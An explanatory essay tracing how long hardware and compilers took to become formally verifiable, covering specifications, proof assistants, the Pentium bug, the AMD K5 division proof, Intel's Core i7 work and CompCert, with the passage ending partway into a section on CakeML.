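# How long software took to become formally verifiable, and what that suggests for machine learning

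## What does it mean to verify software formally, and when is an abstraction stable?

Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a computer can check, that a program or chip meets a written description of what it must do. The proof covers every input the description allows, whereas testing checks the answers for only a sample of inputs.

For a long time, researchers could formally verify only very small programs. Then, field by field, they began to verify things people use: the arithmetic circuits in processors, compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions), operating system kernels and cryptographic libraries. The proof usually came years, and sometimes decades, after engineers had settled what the system was supposed to do. Those delays are one of the few pieces of hard evidence on when machine learning systems might get comparable guarantees. But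 their length depends heavily on what counts as "verified" and when the counting starts, so both need to be defined first.

### Specifications, weak and strong

A formal specification states in a mathematical language what a system must do. For example, the tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, specifies a function that takes an integer x and returns its absolute value y. It begins with the condition that the result is never negative (y ≥ 0). The ordinary program for absolute value meets this condition, but so does a program that ignores x and always returns 0. A verifier will correctly accept both programs, because both meet the specification.

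The tutorial repairs the specification in steps. Adding "if x ≥ 0, then y = x" rules out a program that always returns 0 but leaves the output for negative inputs almost unconstrained, so a program that returns 17 for −5 still passes. After adding "if x < 0, then y = −x", only a program that computes the absolute value satisfies the specification.

That finished specification is hardly more than the program written out again. A specification for sorting, by contrast, can leave out how the sorting happens. *Sort*, a Princeton teaching text on verified algorithms, defines a sorting algorithm as any function whose output is in order and is a permutation of its input, meaning the same elements, possibly rearranged. Without the permutation condition, a function that always returns the empty list would count as a sorting algorithm. With both conditions, the definition fits insertion sort, quicksort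 and mergesort alike, so it can stay the same when one program replaces another.

Nobody can prove that a specification is the right one, because the requirement starts as an idea in someone's head. *Sort* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Writing the specification in two ways and proving them equivalent catches slips, but not misconceptions common to both. The wording also affects how hard the proof is. "Each element is at most its right-hand neighbour" and "each element is at most every later element" describe the same lists, but proving insertion sort correct directly from the second is significantly harder.

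### How a computer checks a proof

A proof is machine-checked when a small program called the proof checker has accepted every step. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software that tracks what remains to be proved and fills in routine steps. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces these tools to Automath in 1967, followed by Coq (now Rocq) in 1984 and Isabelle in 1986. Other well-known proof assistants are HOL Light, ACL2 and Lean.

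Lawrence Paulson, who began Isabelle, describes the design behind several proof assistants in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025). The design dates back to Edinburgh LCF, a system announced in 1975. The software has a data type called "theorem", and the only way to create a value of that type is to apply a rule of logic to axioms or existing theorems. If this small core is sound, the rest of the software can search, guess and contain bugs without producing a false theorem. So it doesn't matter who or what writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025) applies this to language models in *Prediction*, saying that a model may hallucinate nonsense, but the checker will reject the invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Some checkers have also been proved correct themselves.

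Automatic solvers are meant to remove the need for people to write proofs. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula about integers, arrays or machine words and looks for values that make it true. To verify the absolute-value program, a tool can give the solver a formula that describes a failure. For the negative branch, the formula combines three conditions, x < 0, y = −x and y < 0. No integers satisfy all three, so this branch cannot return a negative result.

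Loops are harder to verify because the programmer often has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Most developers have never encountered the logic needed to write one, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). A solver can also stop without an answer. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (Huang, Ebersold et al., 2023) points out that a failed proof attempt does not show that the program is wrong, and that no tool can determine in finite time whether every program is correct. After a failed attempt, the engineer changes the program, the specification or the proof and runs the tool again.

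Another approach, model checking, uses a tool to explore every state a system can reach and either find a path to a bad state or establish that there is none. This is possible for small enough systems because a computer has finitely many states. But each extra bit of memory can double the number of states, so engineers often check a simplified model of the system instead.

A program refines a more abstract description when the description allows everything the program can do. For example, an abstract description of a scheduler might let it run any waiting task next. A scheduler that always runs the task that has waited longest refines that description. In many proofs about large systems, engineers first prove facts about the short abstract description, which is easier, and then use a refinement proof to show that many of those facts also hold for the code.

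### What a proof leaves on trust

Everything a proof assumes without proving is its trusted base. This includes the checker, the model of the hardware and the specification itself.

AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip, together with a proof in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. On its own, that theorem is another weak specification, because a compressor and decompressor that both leave their input unchanged would satisfy it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a weekend of fuzzing the library, which means bombarding it with malformed inputs. After 105 million runs, the verified code had shown no memory errors. The fuzzing did find a memory overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on. It also crashed the part of lean-zip that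 reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about.

For a human reviewer, the size of the trusted base matters more than the size of the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but a person only has to read the specifications and processor definitions they rest on, which are about 26,000 lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) places the danger in these specifications and definitions. Proving facts about the compiled program, rather than its source code, removes the compiler from the trusted base, but models of the processor and of how Linux runs programs remain in it.

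### Three guarantees that go by one name

The guarantee that takes the least work to specify is freedom from crashes and memory errors, because the rules are nearly the same for every program, such as no reading past the end of an array and no division by zero. Dafny checks for many such errors by default. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced security proofs by the company's AI model Claude for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash proofs cover 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled processor and operating system. Such proofs are useful for a library that handles files from untrusted sources, but they don't show that the library gives right answers,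 since a program can be wrong without crashing, like the absolute-value program that always returns 0.

Full functional correctness is much more demanding. The specification has to cover all the relevant behaviour, and the proof shows that the code does what the specification requires. The operating system kernel seL4 has such a proof, and so does the C compiler CompCert, whose proof shows that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes.

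Security properties, which concern what an attacker can learn or change, often don't follow from correctness. Suppose a specification allows a login routine to return any number after a wrong PIN. A routine that returns the correct PIN refines that specification. Secrecy requires runs with different secrets to look the same from outside, and refinement alone does not preserve that property.

So engineers prove security separately from proving that the code meets its specification. Paulson quotes an announcement from Amazon's cloud division about its Nitro Isolation Engine, a small kernel that keeps workloads on its servers apart. The project took three years and 260,000 lines of Isabelle. The team specified a core subset of the kernel, verified that the implementation meets the specification, and then proved confidentiality and integrity as additional results.

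These guarantees cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists security as the only verified property of the kernel ProvenCore, but lists security, functional correctness and memory safety for the cryptographic library HACL*. Keles wants people to name the system and its verified properties instead of talking about "formally verified software". Any claim about the "first verified" kernel or compiler needs to be equally specific, or the dates will not be comparable.

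### When the clock starts and stops

An abstraction is the interface a system presents, such as a programming language, a processor's instruction set, a set of system calls or the definition of a cipher. It counts as stable once someone has published a definition that a later proof could use without material change. We measure the delay before verification from that publication, even if the definition is in plain English, because turning the English into mathematics is part of the delay. Later additions do not change the starting date as long as the part the proof covers keeps its meaning.

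The first-proof lag runs from the stable abstraction to the first machine-checked proof of a realistic implementation. The deployment lag runs from the same point to the first production use of a verified implementation, where production use means that people rely on the system for real work. Huang and colleagues use a looser test, which counts a system as deployed if it is publicly available on the Web. That suits a survey, but here it would count a research prototype as deployed on the day its code went online.

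The last end point is routine verification, when new versions or designs are verified as engineers make them. It rarely has a single date, but it matters a great deal in practice because a proof covers only one version of the code, and the code keeps changing. Paulson thinks hardware has reached this stage and software is still moving toward it. When an end point has not been reached, we can record only a minimum number of years.

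The choice of start date can swamp everything else. The proof of seL4 dates from 2009, and there are at least four plausible places to begin counting:

| Start of the count | Date | Years to the 2009 proof |
|---|---|---|
| First Unix manual, with its list of system calls | 1971 | 38 |
| POSIX, the standard for Unix-style interfaces | 1988 | 21 |
| L4, the earlier family of kernels on which seL4 builds | mid-1990s | about 15 |
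| seL4's own interface | mid-2000s | under 5 |

Unix system calls are the requests by which a program opens a file, starts another program or reads from a device. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does far less than a Unix kernel. It manages memory, threads and messages between programs, and leaves files and networking to ordinary software running on top. Under the definition above, the lag for seL4 is measured from its own interface, because the original L4 interface lacked the access-control scheme at the centre of seL4 and the later proof could not have used it without material change. The designers also shaped the new interface with the proof in mind, which would partly explain a short lag.

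The Unix rows give only lower bounds, because seL4 does not implement the Unix calls and so did not end the Unix lag in 2009. "Under five years" is how long a proof took when the team could choose what to prove. "At least 38 years", or at least 21 if POSIX is the fairer start, describes an interface that much software already depended on and nobody was free to redesign. The Unix figure is more informative and more discouraging for a forecast about systems already in use.

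### Why "realistic" takes judgement

Many first-proof lags are much shorter if the proof doesn't have to be "realistic", because toy proofs came early. Paulson recalls that the state of the art in 1982 was a proof about a parsing algorithm, consisting of one induction and a little simplification. By 1985 Paulson had verified unification, a method for matching logical expressions, with 36 inductions. The proof assistant of the day had no decimal notation or negative numbers, so its users could not write 2 + 2 = 4 or specify absolute value on the integers.

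Toy proofs tend to leave out the details that make real systems hard to verify. Dafny's basic integer type has no upper limit, so the absolute-value program is correct for every integer. A 32-bit signed integer can hold −2,147,483,648 but not its positive counterpart, so the same program using 32-bit integers cannot return the correct answer for that input. Either the specification must exclude the input or the program must handle it separately. Compilers and kernels contain many such cases.

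Some proofs cover a system's design but not its code. Between 1995 and 2005, Paulson verified the designs of cryptographic protocols, including TLS, which secures web connections. Buggy implementations of the protocols still appeared.

A workable test is whether someone who needs a piece of software could use the verified version in place of an ordinary one and accept what it omits. CompCert passes, although it handles a large subset of C rather than the whole language. seL4 passes as a microkernel, though not as a replacement for Unix. A proof about xv6, a small teaching system modelled on the Unix of the 1970s, is harder to judge because xv6 has Unix-style system calls and can run on a real processor, but no business would rely on it.

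## How long did computer hardware take to become verifiable?

The first verified processors were, like xv6, too small for any business to rely on. Hunt (1985), in *FM8501*, was the first to verify a microprocessor down to its gates. Hunt described a 16-bit processor in the logic of Nqthm, the predecessor of ACL2, both as an instruction set and as a network of logic gates, and proved that the gates carry out the instructions.

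A 32-bit version, FM8502, became the base of a "verified stack". Moore and Heule (2017), in *Industrial Use of ACL2*, date the stack to 1987–1992 and describe an assembler, an operating system, compilers and applications on top of the processor, with proofs that they fit together. Hunt designed FM8501 in order to verify it, so, as with seL4, the short delay is weak evidence about delays for interfaces that already had users.

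### What had anyone proved about VIPER?

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed VIPER to be a verified chip that people would use. It was a 32-bit processor for safety-critical systems such as aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they kept it simple by leaving out ordinary interrupts. Marketing literature described VIPER as having "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

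The designers had described VIPER at four levels. The top level gave the effect of each instruction, and the second split each instruction into a sequence of events. The third, the "block" model, described units such as the arithmetic unit, and the fourth described the gates. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Avra Cohn, who worked on the proofs at Cambridge, reported a complete proof that the sequences of events match the instructions. But the same formula stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels, so this proof did not verify any arithmetic. The proof for the block model was unfinished.

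NASA commissioned an outside review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which found too little evidence for the claim of a gate-level proof. It also found that the specification defined addition on strings of 32 bits but never connected those strings to signed numbers, so a programmer could not have used the specification to prove that a VIPER program adds two integers correctly.

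VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, accepted in a foreword to the review that the proof was incomplete, but remained confident in the chip because of simulation, testing and informal argument. The ministry also defended the chip in Parliament, saying that no errors had come to light in the design (Hansard, 1991). *User Threatens Court Action over MoD Chip* (Randell, 1990) reprinted a press report that the chip's first commercial customer, an Australian maker of railway signalling, was threatening to sue for misrepresentation.

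The chip may well have been correct. Cohn found errors in the top two descriptions, but none appeared in the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturer had worked from different documents. A finished proof about those descriptions would therefore have had only an informal connection to the chip. Later industrial projects avoided this problem by automatically translating the engineers' own design files into logic.

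### Decision diagrams and symbolic model checking

In 1986 Randal Bryant published a practical way to compare circuits on all inputs at once, using binary decision diagrams. Each diagram represents a function of bits as a graph in which each node stands for one input bit and has one branch for 0 and another for 1. The software puts the input bits in a fixed order, merges identical parts of the graph and deletes nodes whose branches both lead to the same place. Each function then has exactly one diagram, so two circuits compute the same function if and only if their diagrams are identical.

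A table showing whether 64 bits contain an odd number of 1s needs 2⁶⁴ rows, but the diagram needs only 127 nodes. Diagrams for multiplication, however, grow exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order of the inputs. In 1989, VIPER's designers used a tool based on Bryant's work to recheck the gates of a later version of the chip.

Around 1990, several researchers, including Kenneth McMillan and Edmund Clarke, used the same diagrams for model checking. Ordinary model checkers visited states one at a time, while a symbolic model checker stores a whole set of states as one diagram. It starts with the initial states, computes every state the circuit can reach in one more clock tick, adds those to the set and repeats until the set stops growing. If no bad state is in the final set, the circuit can never reach one. The researchers checked systems with more than 10²⁰ states this way.

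### The Pentium bug

The standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, dates from 1985. It defines how computers represent numbers such as 0.1 or 6 × 10²³, and what results they must give when adding, multiplying or dividing them.

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, because a lookup table in its divider had wrong entries. The best-known example is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which should give 1.33382 but gave 1.33374. In *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson writes that the error was probably insignificant in practice, but that the recall cost nearly half a billion dollars.

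Testing could not have ruled out such errors. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs.

### How to prove that a divider is correct

IEEE 754 defines a correct quotient without reference to how a chip computes it. The result must be what one would get by dividing exactly, with unlimited digits, and then rounding once. For ordinary numbers p and d, with d not zero, the condition is:

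divide(p, d, mode) = round(p/d, mode)

The mode sets the direction of rounding and the precision of the result, which must be correct to the last bit. When rounding to nearest, the result must be the representable number closest to p/d or, if two are equally close, the one whose last bit is 0. Other modes round toward zero, up or down.

AMD was then developing the K5, its competitor to the Pentium. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1998) proved this condition for the K5's division microcode, a program built into the chip. The proof follows the program step by step as it looks up a rough value of 1/d, improves it, uses it to compute four pieces of the quotient and adds the pieces up.

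It begins with the lookup table, which has 128 entries, each for a small range of values of d. The relative error of an entry v is dv − 1. This grows steadily with d, so checking both ends of a range is enough to bound the error in between. ACL2 checked all the entries in about a hundredth of a second and confirmed that the error is always below 3/512.

The program then improves the estimate twice by replacing x with x(2 − xd). If x = (1/d)(1 + ε), then xd = 1 + ε, and the new estimate is (1/d)(1 + ε)(1 − ε) = (1/d)(1 − ε²), so each step squares the relative error. In exact arithmetic, two steps would reduce an initial error of 3/512 to about one part in 850 million. The team allowed for the chip's rounding and proved an error bound of 2⁻²⁸, or about one part in 270 million.

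That is still not accurate enough for a 64-bit result, so the program builds the quotient in pieces. It multiplies p by the estimate to get a first piece q₀, computes the remainder p − q₀d, and repeats the process on the remainder. The team proved that every remainder fits in its register without rounding, so p/d equals exactly q₀ + q₁ + q₂ + r/d, where r is the remainder after three pieces. The fourth piece only approximates r/d.

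Adding the pieces is also difficult because rounding twice can give a wrong answer. For example, 3.46 rounded to one decimal place is 3.5, which then rounds to 4, but the nearest whole number to 3.46 is 3. The K5 therefore uses "sticky" rounding for the intermediate sums. It drops the extra bits but sets the last remaining bit to 1 if any dropped bit was 1, to record that the true value was slightly larger than the truncated one.

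The team proved that the sum of the pieces and the exact p/d give the same result when rounded this way to 66 bits. The error in the fourth piece doesn't matter, because that piece is so small that only its sign, and whether it is zero, can affect those 66 bits. A final rounding to 64 bits or fewer then gives round(p/d, mode).

The proof needed hundreds of supporting lemmas, many about facts that engineers considered obvious. The team modelled the adder, multiplier and rounding circuit but did not verify them, and AMD checked infinities, signed zeros and invalid values by exhaustive testing rather than proof. The model of the rounding circuit appears on both sides of the theorem's equation, so the theorem does not establish that the chip's rounding obeys IEEE 754.

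Even so, the proof covered the real division program of a commercial chip, and according to Moore and Heule the team finished before AMD manufactured the chip. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* describes how analysis for a later proof led AMD to modify the chip's square-root microcode.

### From one instruction to a replacement for testing

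AMD next extended its proofs from microcode to circuits. Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* describes the program AMD used to translate designs its engineers wrote in Verilog into ACL2's logic. Before proving anything about the Athlon processor's arithmetic, the team compared the translated design with AMD's own simulator on 100 million tests.

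Intel relied more on decision diagrams. Its engineers simulate a circuit with variables as inputs instead of 0s and 1s, so that every wire carries a function of the inputs, stored as a diagram. One run can then cover every possible input value. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) trace Intel's focus on verifying arithmetic to the Pentium bug. The company's first large effort, on the Pentium Pro, was a research project, and the work moved into the product team with the Pentium 4.

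Intel went further on the Core i7, launched in 2008, and replaced much of the testing with proof. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes this work on the execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out computations. The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which the processor breaks its instructions. Engineers normally list interesting situations and run random inputs until most of those situations have occurred. For this cluster they dropped that stage but kept some simpler tests. The proofs took about twenty person-years, from a team roughly as large as a normal testing team.

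Three bugs still reached the silicon, the fewest for any cluster on the chip. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Three of the five came from wrong or incomplete specifications. In one of these cases, the cluster correctly followed its protocol for exchanging data with the memory system, but the protocol itself was wrong. The other two bugs came from proof work that the team had not finished in time.

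Smaller companies could do this too. In 2007 Centaur Technology, a designer of x86 processors, challenged Hunt to verify a floating-point adder with 432,322 transistors. *Industrial Hardware and Software Verification with ACL2* (Hunt, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hunt and a graduate student did so in about nine months and found a bug in the adder's handling of 80-bit numbers. By 2016 Centaur was rerunning all its proofs every night, so that bugs introduced one day were found that night and fixed the next day.

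### Why arithmetic hardware came early

A circuit has a fixed number of bits, which makes decision diagrams and symbolic simulation possible. Arithmetic circuits are also simple in structure, which matters because a finite set of inputs can still be too large to test individually, as with 2¹⁶⁰ inputs. The K5 division program is a sequence of 32 assignments with no loops, so its proof needed no loop invariant. Control logic is harder to verify. For the Core i7 cluster, Intel's engineers had to write an invariant with roughly 800 parts.

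IEEE 754 helped because it was a precise specification that the chip's designers had already agreed to meet. It also helped that the quotient of two floating-point numbers is always a fraction, which ACL2 could reason about. Other kinds of floating-point verification had to wait for better tools. Paulson recalls that the HOL family of provers had almost no arithmetic until John Harrison formalised the real numbers in his 1996 thesis. Unlike floating-point arithmetic, many of the Core i7's internal operations had no precise documentation, and Kaivola and colleagues found these among the hardest to specify.

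Chip makers also had a financial reason to verify their designs, because correcting a chip means manufacturing it again, whereas software companies can usually send out a correction. Even at a generous $500,000 per person-year, the Core i7 proofs would have cost $10 million, about a fiftieth of the cost of the Pentium recall.

Intel probably chose to verify arithmetic because a recall was so expensive. Kaivola and colleagues say that when a company both tests a design thoroughly and verifies it, the tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit. The proofs then look like poor value unless a missed bug would be very visible and expensive. AMD's proof came only about a year after the Pentium bug became public, which suggests that the tools were nearly ready and had lacked demand. But Lynch had already included proofs in AMD's plans in 1994, so the recall may not have prompted that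 project.

### What remained unproved

The Core i7 proofs covered one of the four main clusters in each core, and their model left out memory and caches. In *Industrial Proofs with ACL2*, Kaufmann and Moore wrote that proving entire commercial systems correct was impractical for technical and economic reasons.

The proofs also treat a circuit as pure logic. They assume that signals arrive before the next clock tick and that wires do not interfere with each other electrically. Engineers check these assumptions with other tools and by measuring real chips.

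Memory ordering is hard to verify for a different reason. On some processors, if one core writes a message to memory and then sets a flag to announce it, another core can see the flag before the message. Researchers have precisely defined which orders the main instruction sets allow, but proving that a commercial chip obeys those definitions means reasoning about all its cores and caches together.

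Correct results do not guarantee secrecy either. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that extract secrets from processors through side effects such as timing, even when every instruction gives the right result. Bar Kama and Kaivola later adapted Intel's symbolic simulation to look for leaks and found previously unknown potential leaks in the execution cluster.

### Instruction sets that a computer can read

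For a long time, anyone who wanted to verify a processor first had to translate its manual into logic. When researchers at Leeds and Cambridge verified the ARM6 processor in the early 2000s, the Leeds group wrote its own formal specification of the instruction set. Arm later developed a machine-readable definition of its architecture, checked it with the tests it uses for its processors, and released it publicly in 2017.

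Researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and elsewhere developed Sail, a language for defining what a processor's instructions do. A Sail definition gives the registers each instruction reads, the calculation it performs, and the resulting changes to registers and memory. From the same definition, tools can generate an emulator, which engineers can compare with real chips, and definitions for proof assistants such as Isabelle and Rocq. RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V instruction set, has adopted a Sail model as its formal specification. Sail models can also contain mistakes, and people have found bugs in them.

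By 2026 processor definitions were also part of the basis for large proofs about software, such as Google DeepMind's for Signal and Anthropic's no-crash proofs. Paulson's view that hardware verification is already routine is fair for arithmetic and execution units. People have forecast a complete commercial chip with a proof of correctness, but none exists yet.

### The three lags for floating-point units

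Chip makers had a stable definition of floating-point arithmetic from 1985.

| End point | What happened | Date | Years after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof | Proof of the AMD K5's division program | 1995 | 10 |
| First production use | AMD sells the K5 | 1996 | 11 |
| Routine verification | Intel's product teams verify each new design | about 2000 | about 15 |

The date for routine verification relies on *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), which calls such proofs standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects of the previous two decades. That date applies to Intel, whereas Centaur didn't begin work on its adder until 2007, 22 years after the standard.

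The ten-year figure depends on what counts as a proof. Moore and colleagues mention that INMOS had used its own tools to verify microcode on its T800 processor, in work published in 1988. Counting that work would cut the first-proof lag to three years, but part of the proof was done by hand and not checked by a proof checker. Requiring broader coverage would lengthen the lag, because the K5 proof covered only division. Intel set out to verify all of the Pentium Pro's floating-point circuits and published that work in 1999, 14 years after the standard.

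## How long did compilers take?

Compiler verification is older than hardware verification. *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (McCarthy and Painter, 1967) proved a compiler correct 18 years before Hunt verified the FM8501. But nobody had a verified compiler for a widely used programming language until the 2000s.

McCarthy and Painter's source language contained only constants, variables and addition. Their target machine had one working register (the accumulator) and four instructions: load a constant, load a variable, store the accumulator in memory, and add a memory cell to the accumulator. To compile a sum e₁ + e₂, the compiler produces code that computes e₁, stores the result in a free memory cell t, computes e₂ using only the cells after t as scratch space, and then adds cell t. For example, x + 3 becomes "load x, store in t, load 3, add t".

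They proved by induction that the compiled code leaves the value of the expression in the accumulator and changes no memory cell before t. The claim holds for constants and variables, and if it holds for e₁ and e₂, it also holds for e₁ + e₂. The proof needs the condition on memory because otherwise the code for e₂ could overwrite the stored value of e₁.

McCarthy and Painter did this proof on paper, although they hoped that computers would eventually check such proofs. Their machine had no jump instructions, and they expected to have to revise their whole formalism to handle conditionals and "go to" statements. By July 1967 Kaplan had a proof for a simple compiler of programs in the style of Algol, a leading language of the time.

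In 1972 Robin Milner and Richard Weyhrauch worked on a computer-checked proof that a compiler was correct. Their source language had assignments, conditionals and loops, and their target machine kept intermediate results on a stack. When they published, they had checked more than half of the proof with the proof checker Stanford LCF and expected no difficulty with the rest.

### Why a realistic compiler took until the 2000s

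CompCert was the compiler that eventually met the "realistic" test. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed it at the French research institute Inria. It translates a large subset of C into assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions.

C was much harder to define than arithmetic expressions. A C program can run forever, overflow an integer, or change a variable through a pointer (a stored memory address), and a proof needs a mathematical definition of all of these. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports 1,100 lines for defining the source language and another 10,000 for shared groundwork, such as machine integers and a model of memory.

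The early tools could not have handled a proof of that size. Gordon explains in *From LCF to HOL* that Stanford LCF stored every step of a proof, so the computer's memory limited how long a proof could be. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, kept only the resulting theorems. Twenty years after Milner and Weyhrauch's work, Flatau's *A Compiler for NQTHM* (1992) described a compiler with a machine-checked proof. But its source language was the prover's own Lisp-like logic, in which few people wrote software.

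There was also little demand for verified compilers. Leroy points out that people who test ordinary software run the compiled program, so their tests can catch the compiler's mistakes along with the programmer's. Compiler bugs matter more when someone wants to rely on a proof that the source code is correct, which was rare before the 1990s.

The compiler theory that CompCert needed already existed. Leroy describes its methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s and its proof techniques as elementary. Better tools and a reason to do the work probably mattered more than any single new idea.

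### CompCert's chain of languages

CompCert's first target was the PowerPC, a processor common in aircraft. The compiler reaches PowerPC assembly through eight intermediate languages, each a little closer to the machine:

| Translation | What changes |
|---|---|
| Clight (the C subset) to C#minor | C's loops become simpler ones, and operations that depend on types become explicit |
| C#minor to Cminor | Variables whose address the program never takes no longer need a place in memory |
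| Cminor to CminorSel | Operations become ones the processor offers, such as "add a constant" |
| CminorSel to RTL | The program becomes a graph of simple instructions with unlimited temporary variables |
| RTL to LTL | Each temporary variable gets a processor register or a place on the stack |
| LTL to LTLin | The graph becomes a list of instructions with jumps |
| LTLin to Linear | Extra instructions move values between registers and the stack |
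| Linear to Mach | Each function's stack area gets an exact layout |
| Mach to PPC | The instructions become PowerPC assembly |

CompCert has 14 passes, more than the number of languages it uses, because some passes improve the code without changing its language. Most compilers use fewer languages, but the CompCert team found it easier to prove many small translations correct than a few large ones.

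### The theorem about preserved behaviour

The theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour. This means whether the program stops, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array, together with a record of all its input and output. For a source program S and compiled program C, the theorem is:

If the compiler turns S into C, and S has a behaviour B that does not go wrong, then C also has behaviour B.

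The exception for going wrong is necessary because a program might divide by zero and never use the result. An optimising compiler can delete the unused division, so the compiled program runs normally even though the source program goes wrong.

Users want a slightly different guarantee, called refinement, that the source program allows everything the compiled program does. CompCert's proof goes in the other direction because following the source program step by step is easier. The two directions are equivalent here because the compiled program is deterministic. It has only one behaviour for given inputs, so if that behaviour is the source program's, it can't also have one the source program doesn't allow.

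Anything proved about the source program's observable behaviour therefore also holds for the compiled program. But the theorem does not cover running time, and a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

### The simulation argument

If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain, so the team could prove the passes separately. For each pass, they defined when a state of the original program "matches" a state of the transformed program. They then proved that the starting states match, and that whenever the original program takes a step from matching states, the transformed program can take steps with the same input and output to reach a matching state. By induction, the two programs match for as long as they run.

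Defining "match" is the hard part. Suppose a program computes a = x + 1, then b = 2a, and returns b. Nothing uses a after the second step, so the compiler can put a and b in the same register. After that step, the register holds b and the value of a is gone, so the definition can't require every temporary variable to equal the contents of its register.

The definition that works covers only "live" variables, those whose current value the program might still read. The variable a is no longer live after the second step, so losing its value is harmless. Leroy says that with this definition, the rest of the proof is routine and consists of checking each kind of instruction.

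Some passes delete instructions, so one step of the original may match no step in the result. The proof then needs a quantity that shrinks each time this happens. Otherwise an endless loop in the source could match a compiled program that had stopped.

### Checking the result instead of the compiler

For some passes, the team verified only a checker for the output, not the code that produces it. Choosing registers is like colouring a map, because two variables that are live at the same time generally need different registers, just as neighbouring countries need different colours. Good methods for finding a colouring are complicated, but checking one is easy. CompCert therefore runs an unverified colouring program and passes its result to a small verified checker. If the checker finds a conflict, compilation stops with an error.

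This is an example of translation validation, in which a tool checks each translation after the compiler has made it. The idea goes back at least to the 1970s, when Samet's *Proving the Correctness of Heuristically Optimized Code* described a system for proving that low-level programs, including handwritten ones, were correct translations of high-level ones. If the checker is verified, the guarantee is as strong as a proof of the compiler. But a checker may reject correct translations that it cannot confirm.

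### What the proof cost and what it left out

By 2009, CompCert had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler's own algorithms made up 14% of those lines and the correctness proofs 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, give later totals of 135,000 lines and six person-years. (In 2026 an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof for one pass of another verified compiler in about four days, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*.)

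On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard open-source compiler, at its second optimisation level, but more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code.

In the first version of CompCert, unverified code read the C file, checked its types and simplified it. The system's usual assembler and linker, also unverified, turned the assembly code into a runnable file. Users also had to trust the definitions of Clight and PowerPC assembly, Rocq itself, and the tools that turned the compiler from Rocq into a program. According to its release history, CompCert gained a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015, but a 2023 release still fixed small problems in the unverified parts of the front end.

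### What random testing found

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert against ordinary compilers. The team's tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a checksum of their variables' final values. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the output. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

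This only works if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard leaves the results of many operations open, so Csmith analysed each piece of code while generating a program and discarded any piece that might contain such an operation. It also added checks to the arithmetic, for example to prevent overflow.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. The bugs included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

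CompCert also had wrong-code bugs, but in different places. Six were in the unverified front end. One made CompCert treat −1 as a huge positive number in a comparison, so the program returned 0 instead of 1. Two further bugs came from the definition of PowerPC assembly, which omitted the limit on a 16-bit field, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. The assembler rejected it, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

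The Csmith team found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, although they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. After CompCert's developers had verified more of the front end, the team tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs. This is strong evidence that the proof made a practical difference, at least for the parts of C that Csmith covered, which at the time did not include floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers.

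### CakeML and Alive2

CakeML is a verified compiler for a functional language of the same name, which is based on Standard ML and OCaml. Standard ML was an attractive starting point because it already had a mathematical definition, published in 1990. But CakeML's developers still wrote their own definition in the proof assistant HOL4. Their language leaves out parts of Standard ML and evaluates a function's arguments from right to left, not left to right as Standard ML does.

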